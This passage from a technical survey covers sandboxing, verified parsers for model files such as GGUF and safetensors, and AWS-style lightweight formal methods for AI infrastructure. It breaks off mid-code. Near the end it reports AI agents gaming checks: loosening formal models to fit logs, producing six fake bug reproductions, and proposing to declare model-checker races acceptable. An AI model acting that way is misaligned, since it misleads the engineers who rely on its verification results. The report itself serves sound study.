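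In tests, VeriWasm caught all 11 bugs collected from earlier sandboxes and accepted all 119 legitimate modules, 103 of them from Fastly's customers. The median check took under two seconds. But Bosamiya and colleagues report that VeriWasm missed a real vulnerability in Lucet and Wasmtime because its specification handled signed numbers incorrectly. The latest release listed in Lib.rs' *VeriWasm* (2021) is from October 2021.

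The last method verifies one error-prone part of a compiler already in use. Cranelift uses a list of rules to turn its internal operations into processor instructions. VanHattum and colleagues' tool, Crocus, uses a solver to search for an input on which the two sides of a rule differ. For instance, rotating the eight-bit number 00000001 right by one place should give 10000000. If a rule uses the processor's 64-bit rotation, the 1 moves to the highest bit of the 64-bit register, and the lowest eight bits are all zero. The solver would return this case as a counterexample.

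Crocus covers the integer operations of WebAssembly 1.0 on 64-bit Arm, and its successor, Arrival, adds memory access and floating-point operations. In *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics*, McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used Arrival to verify 10,807 paths through the rules, and 97.8% of the paths within its scope took 11 minutes in total. They derived 93% of their instruction specifications from Arm's own, which matters because earlier work had wrongly verified a faulty division rule. Dividing −128 by −1 gives 128, which is too large for a signed 8-bit integer, but the code returned a wrong answer instead of stopping. WebAssembly has no 8-bit integers, so the bug did not endanger its sandbox.

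| Tool | What users still have to trust | Bugs found | Run-time overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| vWasm | F* and its solver, OCaml, x86 model, assembly printer, assembler | More than 15, none in the sandbox | 3.5–7.5 times slower than other compilers |
| rWasm | Rust compiler | None in the same random tests | 3–26% against three runtimes |
| VeriWasm | Disassembler, match between model and checker | 11 of 11 known bugs, but missed another | None added |
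| Crocus | Solver, handwritten specifications, rest of Cranelift | 3 known, 2 new | None added |
| Arrival | Solver, remaining specifications, rest of Cranelift | At least 1 new | None added |

The last three run before the program does, so they don't slow it down, but the code Cranelift generates is slower than ordinary compiled code. On seven standard benchmarks that Yedidia reported in 2024, version 16 of Wasmtime was 47% slower on a cloud server and 67% slower on an Apple M1. For an operator choosing today, Wasmtime with partly verified rules is more practical than vWasm, but it offers much less assurance than a proof of the sandbox. Wasmtime's documentation page *crocus* calls the Crocus tool a prototype.

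### Lightweight Fault Isolation

Yedidia's system, LFI, doesn't use WebAssembly and instead applies the mask directly to ordinary machine code. On the same benchmarks, it was 6% to 7% slower than unprotected code. One reason is that Arm processors can apply the mask as part of a simple read or write without slowing it down. LFI also accepts handwritten assembly, which WebAssembly does not. Developers have to recompile their code, but the sandbox's security doesn't depend on the compiler, because a small checker inspects the compiled code. The checker's core was about 300 lines of Rust in the 2024 version.

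Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, proved that this checker accepts only confined programs. The checker has a list of permitted instructions, which a program may use in any order, so the proof can treat each instruction separately. It uses an invariant, as the proof of `same` did. In simplified form, the invariant is that `x21` holds the base and that `x18`, the stack pointer and the next instruction's address are in or near the region. For each permitted instruction, a solver has to show that

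if the invariant holds before the instruction, no access outside the region succeeds, and either the invariant still holds afterwards or the program stops

An Arm instruction is 32 bits long, so there are only 2^32 possibilities. The researchers ran the checker on all of them and passed each accepted instruction to the solver, along with Arm's formal description of what the instruction does. This took about 20 hours on 160 processor cores for each of LFI's two memory layouts. The only part they wrote by hand was the invariant, which is about 20 lines long. While doing the proof, they found omissions in LFI's written specification but no bugs in the checker. Earlier versions of the checker did have bugs, because some permitted instructions changed registers in ways the developers hadn't expected.

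This took far less work than seL4's proof, but it establishes only one property, which the designers had made easy to check. It assumes that LFI's runtime, which loads sandboxes and handles their system calls, is correct.

LFI is now part of LLVM, but only the Arm version is close to complete. LLVM's 23.1 documentation marks the x86 rewrites for memory access and jumps as not yet implemented. Yedidia and Garfinkel had already measured a 7.1% overhead on x86, so speed isn't the obstacle. The proof is harder to extend to x86, because instructions vary in length and the checker would have to recognise whole sequences of them. LLVM's Arm version also reserves different registers from the published proof, so someone would have to rerun the proof, which should mostly take computer time.

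### Containers, gVisor and Firecracker

Most services that run untrusted code use heavier isolation than WebAssembly. Containers share the host's Linux kernel, so a bug in it can expose every container on the machine. Google's gVisor handles most of a program's system calls in a separate process, which keeps the program away from most of the host kernel. Firecracker, which AWS developed for its serverless services, gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel.

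| Option | Start-up | Overhead | Compatibility | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Usually under a second | Almost none for computation | Nearly all Linux programs | None |
| gVisor | Similar to a container | Low for computation, high for system calls | Most Linux programs | None |
| Firecracker | As little as 125 ms, according to AWS | Low for computation | Linux programs, in a guest | None for the whole system |
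| WebAssembly | About 100 times faster than a process, in Firefox | 47–67% for Wasmtime 16 | Recompiled code, few system calls, no run-time code generation | Partial, mainly on Arm |
| LFI | No new process or virtual machine | 6–7% | Recompiled code, including assembly | Checker on Arm, not the runtime |

Yedidia timed a system call that does no work at 0.16 microseconds on Linux, 12 microseconds in gVisor and 0.026 microseconds in LFI. gVisor's overhead will hardly slow a program that mostly calculates, but it will noticeably slow one that opens thousands of small files. Firecracker depends on KVM, but SeKVM's proof covers only a modified research version of KVM.

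Compatibility will probably decide which sandbox operators use for programs that AI models write. These programs are often in Python and use libraries such as NumPy, which contain compiled code. Running them in WebAssembly requires recompiling the Python interpreter and every such library. A microVM can run them unchanged, and its startup time of 125 milliseconds is short compared with the time a model takes to write the program. WebAssembly and LFI are better suited to small plug-ins, customer functions that run very often, and individual C libraries. An operator can also put a WebAssembly sandbox inside a microVM, so that an attacker needs a flaw in both to escape.

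### Host functions, speculation and GPUs

None of these proofs covers the functions the host supplies. A host function runs with the host's privileges, so an error in it can undo the isolation even if every instruction in the sandbox is safe. The host must also check the data it gets back from the sandbox. For example, if a sandboxed image decoder reports the size of a picture, the host must check that number before copying that many bytes. RLBox, a library for sandboxing, marks all data from the sandbox as tainted. The compiler then rejects any code that uses this data without a check, but the programmer still has to write the check correctly.

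Speculative execution is another gap. A processor predicts which instructions come next and starts them early. It discards the results of a wrong prediction, but traces can remain in its caches, from which another program may be able to infer secret data. The vWasm and rWasm work does not cover such leaks. WebAssembly is exposed because its safety depends partly on checks that decide where the program goes next, and a wrong prediction can bypass them. Yedidia argues that a program's own wrong predictions can't make it read outside its region under LFI, because LFI's mask changes the address itself. One sandbox might still influence the processor's predictions in another sandbox or in the host.

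Newer Arm processors can keep those guesses separate, though Linux did not yet support this in 2024. *Hardware-Assisted Fault Isolation* (Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a small processor extension that would address speculative leaks and reduce overhead. Until such hardware is common, it is safer to keep customers who don't trust each other in separate processes or virtual machines, with the processor's protections switched on, than to rely on software fault isolation alone.

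Masks and guard pages constrain only CPU instructions, so the sandbox does not cover code running on a GPU. If a host function let a module launch arbitrary GPU kernels, no theorem about the module would limit what those kernels could read. The host can instead offer a narrower function, such as one that sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. Code that needs PyTorch and direct GPU access has to run in a container or virtual machine with a GPU attached, where isolation depends on the driver, the firmware and the IOMMU. The 4 GiB memory limit in LFI and standard WebAssembly would also keep most large models out of the sandbox.

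A correct sandbox still allows everything the host has permitted. If an agent's program may read a customer's file and open network connections, it can send the file to a stranger without breaking any rule. The host can prevent this by leaving the network function out of the module's imports, or by limiting it to a short list of addresses. The host also has to limit running time and total memory use, since a program that loops forever satisfies vWasm's theorem at every step.

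## Verified parsers for model files and network inputs

A sandbox confines untrusted programs, but an AI service also reads untrusted data, usually with its full privileges. Its parsers turn bytes into structured data, such as a list of tensors or the fields of a network message. Parsers are exposed because they handle an attacker's bytes before any other code has checked them. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Linux file that parses TCP headers, which had been in the kernel for about 20 years when a developer added a missing bounds check in 2019.

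### A size that wraps around

Suppose a model file declares a tensor of n numbers, each 8 bytes long. The loader reserves 8n bytes and then copies the numbers in. A hostile file sets n to 2^61 + 1:

8 · (2^61 + 1) = 2^64 + 8

A 64-bit integer cannot hold this result, so it wraps around to 8. The loader reserves 8 bytes, enough for one number, and then copies the attacker's data far past the end of them. Comparing the calculated size with the size of the file doesn't help, because 8 bytes fit in any file. The loader has to check the count before it multiplies:

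n ≤ (bytes left in the file) / 8

Similar errors have occurred repeatedly in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Its GGUF format stores compressed weights and a description of the model in one binary file. In July 2025, GCVE's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) recorded an overflow in the GGUF loader. t1b4n3's *CVE 2025 53630* explains that the code added up the sizes of all the tensors without checking the total. Sizes of 2^63, 2^63 and 64 bytes each fit in a 64-bit integer, but their sum wraps around to 64.

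The developers fixed that error but missed others in the same function. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) reported that a crafted file could still make the loader reserve too little memory and write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of the buffer. Later the same month, GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) reported that certain tensor dimensions made another function return a size of about 4 MB instead of exabytes. In May, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) reported a missing upper limit on the value that controls how the file aligns its data. A proof of arithmetic safety would have had to cover all these calculations, including the ones the first fix missed.

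A prompt can also be hostile input. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) records a memory overflow in llama.cpp's tokenizer, caused by confusion between signed and unsigned integers.

### Other data formats

Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing models, released the safetensors format in 2022. A safetensors file starts with an 8-byte number that gives the header's length, followed by a JSON header listing each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and then the raw numbers. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) counts more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face that use the format. It also warns that a malformed file, such as one with overlapping tensors, can still cause a denial of service.

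ONNX files store a model's operations and weights in Google's Protocol Buffers encoding. Large weights can also be in separate files, so the loader has to check that the paths to those files don't lead outside the model's folder.

### Why a verified parser cannot fix pickle

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. Some instructions build numbers and lists, while others import a function by name and call it. Programs need this to restore complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to run a shell command as soon as somebody loads the model.

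A verified pickle parser would also run the attacker's command, because its specification would define loading a file as executing the file's instructions.

Scanners can search a file for dangerous calls before anyone loads it. However, *DITTO* (2026) points out that frameworks can pack pickle data inside ZIP or TAR archives, so a scanner has to find the same data that the framework would load. Switching to a format that holds only data, such as safetensors, is safer, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) reports that developers can't save the model's architecture in a safetensors file.

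Inference engines have also used pickle for messages between their own processes. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes engines that received these messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and unpickled them unsafely, so an attacker who could send a message could run code on the server. The Hacker News (2025) traces the flaw to Meta's Llama framework. Developers had copied the code between projects, sometimes line for line. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ* lists vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM among the affected projects.

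Orca Security has since found three more unsafe deserialisation flaws in SGLang, all with 2026 vulnerability numbers. Two let an attacker run code without logging in if the operator had exposed to the network either the feature that generates images and other media or the one that splits inference between machines. The third was in the code that handles crash dumps.

Most messages between these processes only need to carry data such as tokens and settings. Developers could specify a format for these messages and generate a verified parser from the specification.

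### How EverParse generates a parser

EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, works this way. A programmer describes the format in a language called 3D, which resembles C's type definitions. A simple tensor might look like this:

```
typedef struct _TENSOR {
  UINT32 Count { Count <= 500000000 };
  UINT64 Values[:byte-size Count * 8];
} TENSOR;
```

The condition in braces limits the count. Without it, EverParse would reject the description before generating a parser, because `Count * 8` could exceed the largest 32-bit integer.

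EverParse translates the description into F*, the language behind HACL*, and assembles a parser from small verified parts for numbers, pairs, arrays and choices. It then generates C code that checks whether a buffer holds a valid `TENSOR`. Swamy and colleagues proved that the generated code:

- never reads outside the buffer and never overflows in its calculations;
- accepts only inputs that match the description, and rejects a matching input only if a custom check written by the programmer fails;
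- never reads the same byte twice.

The last property matters when two virtual machines share memory. Without it, an attacker could send a message with a length of 100, wait for the receiver to check the length, and change it to 60,000 before the receiver reads it again to copy the data.

EverParse can also generate serializers, which turn data back into bytes. In simplified form, two more theorems then hold for any value v and any byte sequences b₁ and b₂:

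parse(serialize(v)) = v

if parse(b₁) = v and parse(b₂) = v, then b₁ = b₂

The second theorem means that each value has only one valid encoding. Not every format has this property. In CBOR, a compact binary alternative to JSON, the bytes `05` and `18 05` both mean the number 5, so two files with the same content can have different hashes. A stricter version of CBOR allows only the shorter form. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that every value in that version has a single encoding.

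Users still have to trust the format description, F*, its solver, the translation from 3D and into C, and the C compiler.

### Hyper-V and the speed of verified parsers

Microsoft uses EverParse in the virtual switch of its hypervisor, Hyper-V. The switch carries network traffic between virtual machines and the outside world. It runs inside the Windows kernel, so a malicious virtual machine could attack the host with a malformed message. Swamy and colleagues replaced handwritten parsers with more than 23,000 lines of C, which EverParse generated from about 5,000 lines of message format descriptions. Verifying the descriptions and generating the code took 82 seconds on a laptop. According to slides from an IETF meeting, the verified code now checks every packet that passes through Hyper-V in Windows 10, Windows 11 and the Azure cloud.

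Microsoft required the new parsers to add no more than 2% to the processor cycles per byte. They met this limit, and in some configurations were slightly faster than the old code because they avoided copying data. Microsoft has not published the detailed measurements. A separate security team fuzzed the parsers and found no bugs. Several fuzzers stopped being useful because the parsers rejected all their input before it could reach the code behind them.

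Describing the formats took much longer than generating the code. *3DGen* (2024) cites 18 months of work for Hyper-V, where some formats were proprietary and had changed over many years. 3DGen uses AI models to draft descriptions, but someone still has to check that each draft matches the real format.

Ramananandro and colleagues published more detailed timings for their CBOR tools, which they compared with two unverified C libraries.

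| Task | Verified code | QCBOR | TinyCBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and parse a record of 8 numbers | 3.33 µs | 1.91 µs | 3.78 µs |
| Serialize the record | 0.57 µs | 0.23 µs | 0.29 µs |
| Find a key among 8,000 entries | 138 µs | 282 µs | 306 µs |
| Read 100 million numbers, after checking them | 4.92 s | 2.91 s | 2.68 s |

The verified code finds keys faster because it has already checked that they are in order and that each has only one encoding, so it can compare raw bytes and stop early. It is slow on the nested lists in the last row because it goes through each inner list twice. The developers think this can be fixed.

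EverParse's 3D language describes binary formats, but requests to an AI service usually arrive as HTTP, which is text. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) handles HTTP by placing a verified preprocessor in front of EverParse. The paper also writes the access rules into the format description, so any request that parses is authorised. A gateway in front of a cluster could use the same design.

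### Rust parsers and existing C code

Vest generates parsers and serializers in Rust and verifies them with Verus, which was also used to verify Atmosphere and VeriSMo. Cai, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested Vest on Bitcoin blocks, the opening messages of TLS 1.3 connections, and WebAssembly files. The parsers were at least as fast as handwritten ones, and verification was orders of magnitude faster than in comparable earlier work. Vest also protects against basic side-channel attacks, which its developers say no such tool had done before.

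Vest is probably a more natural choice than EverParse for a new Rust service, though its documentation still describes it as a research project. EverParse has been in production for years, and its CBOR library is also available in safe Rust. When Ramananandro and colleagues compared the two, Vest did not support recursive formats such as CBOR, in which a list can contain other lists.

A verified parser can also help to test an unverified one. *VUPER* (2026) presents a parser generator for a compact binary encoding of ASN.1, a standard language for describing messages, and uses the generated parsers as a reference. If an unverified parser gives a different result for the same input, one of the two has departed from the standard, probably the unverified one.

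Developers who want to keep their existing C code can try to prove it memory-safe. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports that AI agents did this for parts of the decoder in a widely used compression library. The agents proved 22 theorems in Rocq, while people controlled the specifications. The work exposed undefined behaviour when the decoder received no input. This approach would be harder to apply to llama.cpp's loader, which is written in C++ rather than C.

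### Where lean-zip failed

lean-zip, the verified compression library mentioned in the first section, began as an experiment by Kim Morrison of the organisation that develops Lean. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how a general-purpose Claude model wrote a readable Lean version of zlib, ran zlib's existing tests on it and proved its main properties. The one-gigabyte limit in the main theorem comes from the way the AI built the proof, not from the compression format.

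That theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, not hostile files that no compressor produced, which are the most important case for security. To test how lean-zip handles such files, a researcher writing on kirancodes.me had an AI agent run 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't assume the code was correct.

The two bugs it found both arose from the size field in a ZIP file's header:

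- In the unproved file `Archive.lean`, the function `readExact` passed the declared size to Lean's file-reading function without comparing it with the size of the file. The ordinary `unzip` program makes this comparison.
- The overflow in Lean's runtime was in the function `lean_alloc_sarray`. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger it.

A check in `readExact` would have blocked this route to the overflow, but only a change to the runtime could remove the overflow itself. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) records a fix on 14 April that makes the runtime check its size calculations and stop with an out-of-memory error if one overflows.

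The C library zlib still has memory errors in its own code. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* lists a high-severity buffer overflow, and Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes an AI model that found further bugs. The tests differed, so they don't give a fair comparison of bug rates, but lean-zip's result is a good one for code that no person wrote.

Speed is a bigger concern for code written in Lean. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean decompressor for Zstandard, a compression format. AI models took about 20 minutes to prove that one of its decoding tables was always well formed, but the decompressor ran ten times slower than the standard command-line tool.

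### What a verified model loader would take

Nobody appears to have published a verified loader for safetensors, GGUF or ONNX. The core of a specification for safetensors would be short. For each tensor, with exact arithmetic that cannot wrap around:

start ≤ end ≤ length of the data section

end − start = number of elements · bytes per element

A GGUF loader must check that no two tensors overlap. According to *MemVanta* (2026), the other checks it needs include alignment, tokenizer data and the model's architecture settings.

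Speed should not be an obstacle to using verified parsers. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that safetensors headers are a few kilobytes, while a model with 7 billion parameters is about 15 GB. The weights are raw numbers that need no parsing, so even a header parser ten times slower than usual would not noticeably slow loading.

The formats cause more trouble. The safetensors header is JSON text, which 3D cannot describe, and the same model can be stored as different files because the spacing and order of entries can vary. GGUF is binary and would suit EverParse better, but it uses 64-bit sizes, and the 2022 version of 3D supports only 32-bit array sizes. GGUF also has a table in one part of the file that gives positions in another. Swamy and colleagues found a similar layout in one Hyper-V message and had to check it with handwritten code that updated counters. EverParse proved that this code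 was memory-safe, but not that it enforced the intended layout.

Developers could build a verified ONNX parser on the earlier verified parsers for Protocol Buffers that Swamy and colleagues mention. The ONNX parser would have to support recursion, because an ONNX operation can contain a graph of further operations.

Verifying parsers for model files and network inputs looks easier than verifying an OS kernel. EverParse's description of TCP headers takes 279 lines, and one for GGUF would probably take a similar number. Until somebody writes it, an operator can run the existing GGUF header parser in a WebAssembly sandbox and check the positions it returns with a function outside the sandbox, which would be short enough to prove correct.

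A verified loader would still pass on dangerous content in a valid file. GGUF files can include a chat template, a short program that arranges messages into a prompt. Running the template without restrictions could let an attacker execute arbitrary code, as loading a pickle file can. The loader would also accept weights that an attacker had altered to make the model misbehave. To detect the alteration, the operator needs a signature or hash from the model's developer.

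## Lightweight formal methods at cloud providers

Some of the worst failures in a cluster come from interactions between programs. Two machines can each take a reasonable step, but in an order nobody expected, and lose data or cause an outage. The software involved is usually too large and changes too often for a full proof. Amazon has spent fifteen years developing lightweight formal methods, which take less effort. They use design models, reference models and automated checks to find bugs without proving the whole program correct.

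### Modelling a design

Engineers at AWS have used TLA+ since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015). TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of variables and the actions that can change them. A model checker searches the states those actions can reach for one that breaks an invariant.

*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many engineers struggled with TLA+ because it resembles mathematics more than programming. AWS therefore also uses P, a language in which engineers model a design as state machines that send each other messages. The team behind S3, AWS's storage service, used P when it changed S3 so that a read always returns the latest write. The models exposed several design errors early in development.

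Saving a training checkpoint is a good candidate for this method. Consider a job that saves its weights in several files, called shards, along with a manifest, a small file that lists them. After a crash, the job looks for a manifest and loads the shards it lists. The design should satisfy this invariant:

if a manifest is visible, every shard it lists is complete

An operating system usually keeps newly written data in a memory cache and copies it to disk later, in whatever order is convenient. Each file is therefore in one of three states, "none", "cached" or "durable", and a crash erases any file that is only cached. In TLA+, the action that writes the manifest might look like this:

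```
Publish ==
  /\ manifest = "none"
  /\ \A s \in Shards : shard[s] # "none"
  /\ manifest' = "cached"
  /\ UNCHANGED shard
```

Here `/\` means "and", `\A` means "for all", `#` means "is not equal to", and `manifest'` is the manifest's state after the action. Other actions write a shard to the cache, copy a cached file to disk, or crash the machine. The invariant becomes:

```
manifest # "none" => \A s \in Shards : shard[s] # "none"
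```

With two shards, the model checker finds a failure in five steps.

| Action | Shard 1 | Shard 2 | Manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write shard 1 | cached | none | none |
| Write shard 2 | cached | cached | none |
| Publish | cached | cached | cached |
| Copy manifest to disk | cached | cached | durable |
| Crash | none | none | durable |

The job wrote the files in the right order, but only the manifest reached the disk before the crash. An ordinary test would reveal this bug only if the machine failed in that short interval. Changing the condition in `Publish` to `shard[s] = "durable"` fixes it by making the job wait for every shard to reach the disk. The model then has 11 reachable states, and the invariant holds in all of them.

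A real checkpoint can have thousands of shards, and each extra shard roughly triples the number of states, so twenty shards give about 3.5 billion. Engineers therefore check cases with two or three shards and assume that larger numbers cause no new kind of failure.

A correct model also doesn't guarantee correct code, because a programmer may still forget to wait for the disk. To help catch such mistakes, AWS built PObserve in 2023. It checks that the P model allows the behaviour recorded in a running system's logs.

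Models can also give engineers the confidence to make a system faster. By modelling how Aurora, an AWS database, commits transactions across machines, a team found a way to reduce the network round trips per commit from 2 to 1.5 without weakening its safety properties.

### ShardStore and its reference models

In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) checked the actual code of ShardStore, the program that stores S3 customers' data on disk. ShardStore had about 44,000 lines of Rust, and its engineers changed it constantly. The team considered a full proof impractical and instead wrote reference models, which are much simpler programs with the same interface. The reference model for ShardStore's elaborate on-disk index, for example, is an ordinary hash table in memory.

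A test generates a random sequence of operations, runs it on both versions and compares the results after each step. AWS runs tens of millions of these sequences before every deployment. When one fails, a tool shortens it to make the bug easier to understand. It reduced one failing sequence from 61 operations with 9 crashes to 6 operations with 1 crash.

Crashes need a weaker comparison because ShardStore may lose very recent writes. After a simulated crash, the test checks that

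if ShardStore had reported a write as durable, its data is still readable

unless a later write replaced it. The same kind of test would suit checkpoint code. It could save, crash and reload in random order, and compare the outcome with a model that only remembers which checkpoints were complete.

To test concurrent operations, the team used tools that control the order in which threads run. One tool tries every order for small pieces of code, and another samples random orders for tests that can exceed a million steps. In one bug they caught, a task wrote new index data to disk but had not yet recorded its location. A second task, which was reclaiming unused space, found no record of the data and discarded it. The first task then recorded a location that no longer held anything.

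These checks kept 16 issues out of production: 5 in ordinary operation, 5 involving crashes and 6 involving concurrency. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models. The initial work took two experts nine months and a third expert three months, or 21 person-months. That is about a sixth of the effort of seL4's proof, for five times as much code. The models and checks add one line for every five lines of implementation.

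In return, the team accepted that the checks could miss bugs. At one point, every test used a cache so large that none of them ran the code that handles cache misses. A reviewer found a bug in that code, and the tests found it too once the engineers made the cache smaller. The team also had no effective way to check for crashes during concurrent operations, and such crashes matter when many machines write a checkpoint at once.

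### Fault injection, Kani and Cedar

Other AWS teams run a whole distributed system inside a single-threaded simulator that controls timing and message order, so they can replay any failure exactly. Brooker and Desai also describe experiments that inject faults into live systems. Amazon's online shop ran 733 of these to prepare for its 2024 Prime Day sale. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study in which mishandled nonfatal errors caused 92% of the catastrophic failures in the tested systems.

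AWS uses stronger methods at security boundaries. Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, checks all inputs and executions up to a set limit. The developers of Firecracker, AWS's small virtual machines, used Kani to prove key properties of the code that presents virtual disks and network cards to an untrusted guest. The ShardStore team used a similar tool, Crux, to prove that no corrupted data up to a certain size could crash the code that reads it from disk. They tested larger inputs with a fuzzer.

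AWS reserves full proofs for small, critical components, such as the Nitro Isolation Engine and Cedar, its language for access rules. The Cedar team wrote one version in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it has certain security properties. The proof does not cover the production version, written in Rust, which the team tested against the Dafny version on generated inputs.

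### The outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted many of its services for fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a race in the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. One program produces plans that list which addresses to use, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, apply them. With invented plan numbers, the failure went as follows:

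1. Enactor A checks that plan 1 is newer than the plan in use, then runs into long delays.
2. Enactor B applies plan 9 everywhere and starts deleting old plans.
3. A, relying on its earlier check, replaces plan 9 with plan 1 at DynamoDB's main address.
4. B deletes plan 1 because it is old, which leaves the main address with no servers behind it.

The deletion also prevented the Enactors from applying any further plans, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

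Checking a TLA+ or P model against the invariant "no Enactor deletes a plan in use" could find this race, but only if the model treated A's check and A's update as separate steps. Merging them would remove the delay between them and hide the bug. Brooker and Desai list DynamoDB among the services whose teams use P, but AWS has not said whether anyone had modelled this part of it, and a company's general use of formal methods is weak evidence about any particular component.

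The DynamoDB errors lasted less than three hours. Much of the remaining disruption came from EC2, which runs customers' virtual machines and uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers. Once the database recovered, EC2 had so many servers to re-register that attempts timed out, and the retries added more work. Engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

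Brooker and Desai call a failure metastable if the system can't recover without intervention after the original trigger has gone. EC2's collapse fits that description. Brooker and Desai note that traditional models, which are used to check that nothing bad happens and that something good eventually does, are poorly suited to such failures. AWS increasingly studies these failures with simulations, but the tools are still at an early stage. An AI service whose users all retry after an outage could get stuck in the same way, even if a model of its design had passed every check.

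### Other targets in an AI cluster

Distributing new weights to inference servers can cause a race similar to the one in DynamoDB. A slow server may decide to load version 5 just before a clean-up job deletes it. The design needs the invariant that the clean-up job never deletes a version that any server is using or about to load.

A scheduler's main invariant is that no GPU belongs to two jobs at once unless they are meant to share it. Many clusters schedule jobs with Kubernetes, which stores its state in a database called etcd. The Raft protocol keeps copies of etcd on different machines in agreement. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes how the company used AI, TLA+ and its own commercial simulator to model and check the Raft code in etcd and in a library from HashiCorp.

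vLLM's management of KV-cache blocks would suit a reference model like ShardStore's, since a simple table could record which requests may use each block. Cedar could control who may download weights or which tools an agent may call, though someone still has to write the right policy.

TLA+ is less suitable for verifying secrecy. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) explains that TLA+ describes a system as a set of behaviours, each a sequence of states. A TLA+ property applies to one behaviour at a time, but the confidentiality theorems for seL4 and SeKVM compare two runs.

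### Models written by AI

Writing a formal model of a real system used to take experts months. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could do it for eleven systems. The benchmark checks whether a TLA+ model has valid syntax, runs, conforms to the code, and satisfies the required invariants. To measure conformance, it records what the real system does and checks whether the TLA+ model allows the same steps.

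In a rerun with newer AI models, which the team described on the SIGOPS blog in May 2026, scores were near 100% for syntax but averaged about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants. When asked to model etcd's Raft code, Claude had essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. ZooKeeper keeps only the latest vote from each server, but Claude's specification of it also kept the old ones. The specification also merged two steps that the code performs separately, which ruled out behavior that occurs in every election. Merging steps in a similar way could hide the DynamoDB race.

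Better tools have since closed most of this gap. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents write a model of a program, compare it with the program's logs and repair the model. Agents sometimes make the model fit the logs by loosening it too much. One such repair let a delayed message erase committed data, which the model checker caught because it broke an invariant. With Claude Opus 4.8, Specula scored 100% on every SysMoBench measure for five systems, while the same AI model without these tools scored 70% on conformance. Specula also found 62 bugs in those systems, compared with 2 for the unaided agent.

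Across 48 systems, Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The team had reported 89, and developers had confirmed 68. The bugs include 15 in MongoDB, none yet confirmed, and 25 in SONiC, an operating system for data-centre switches that Microsoft originally developed. The median cost per system was $57, and the median time was 3.69 hours. Results depend heavily on the AI model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only 10 of the 62 bugs, and it produced six fake reproductions of supposed bugs by putting the running program into an illegal state. Cheng and colleagues warn that even a formal model with perfect scores may differ from the code in ways that don't appear in the logs.

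Lightweight formal methods also work on hypervisors. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) reports that an OpenAI Codex agent wrote executable specifications for pKVM, the hypervisor in Google's Android, and found four previously unknown bugs. Some of them could leak a guest's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's memory.

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. Claude wrote models in Lean and sometimes TLA+, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this an excellent way to find bugs but note that it doesn't show the code is correct. Claude may have left an error path out of the model, and a proof about the model would not reveal the omission.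 Wayne also reports in his newsletter, Computer Things, that when a model checker found a race, an AI agent often proposed declaring the race acceptable or assuming that it never happens.

Formalisation may not always be the best way to find such bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that the simplest of four ways of using language models to find logic errors worked best. A formal model is more valuable if engineers keep using it, as the ShardStore team does before every deployment. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running an AI-written model and the real program on the same generated inputs, which would expose some of the differences between them.

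## Memory-safe languages compared with full verification

A memory-safe language prevents most memory errors without anyone writing a model or a proof. Python, Java and TypeScript do this with run-time checks and a garbage collector, which frees memory once nothing refers to it. Rust instead enforces much of memory safety at compile time and doesn't need a garbage collector, so it can replace C and C++ in OS kernels, firmware and other code where a garbage collector is impractical.

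### How Rust prevents memory errors

Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* describes a typical memory error, a use-after-free, in llama.cpp's server. An optional setting frees the model and its vocabulary when the server is idle, but a worker thread may still be using the vocabulary for a request. An attacker who gets their own data into the freed memory may be able to run code on the server.

In Rust, every value has one owner, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through references, but no reference may outlive the value. The compiler therefore rejects this program:

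```
let vocab = load_vocab();
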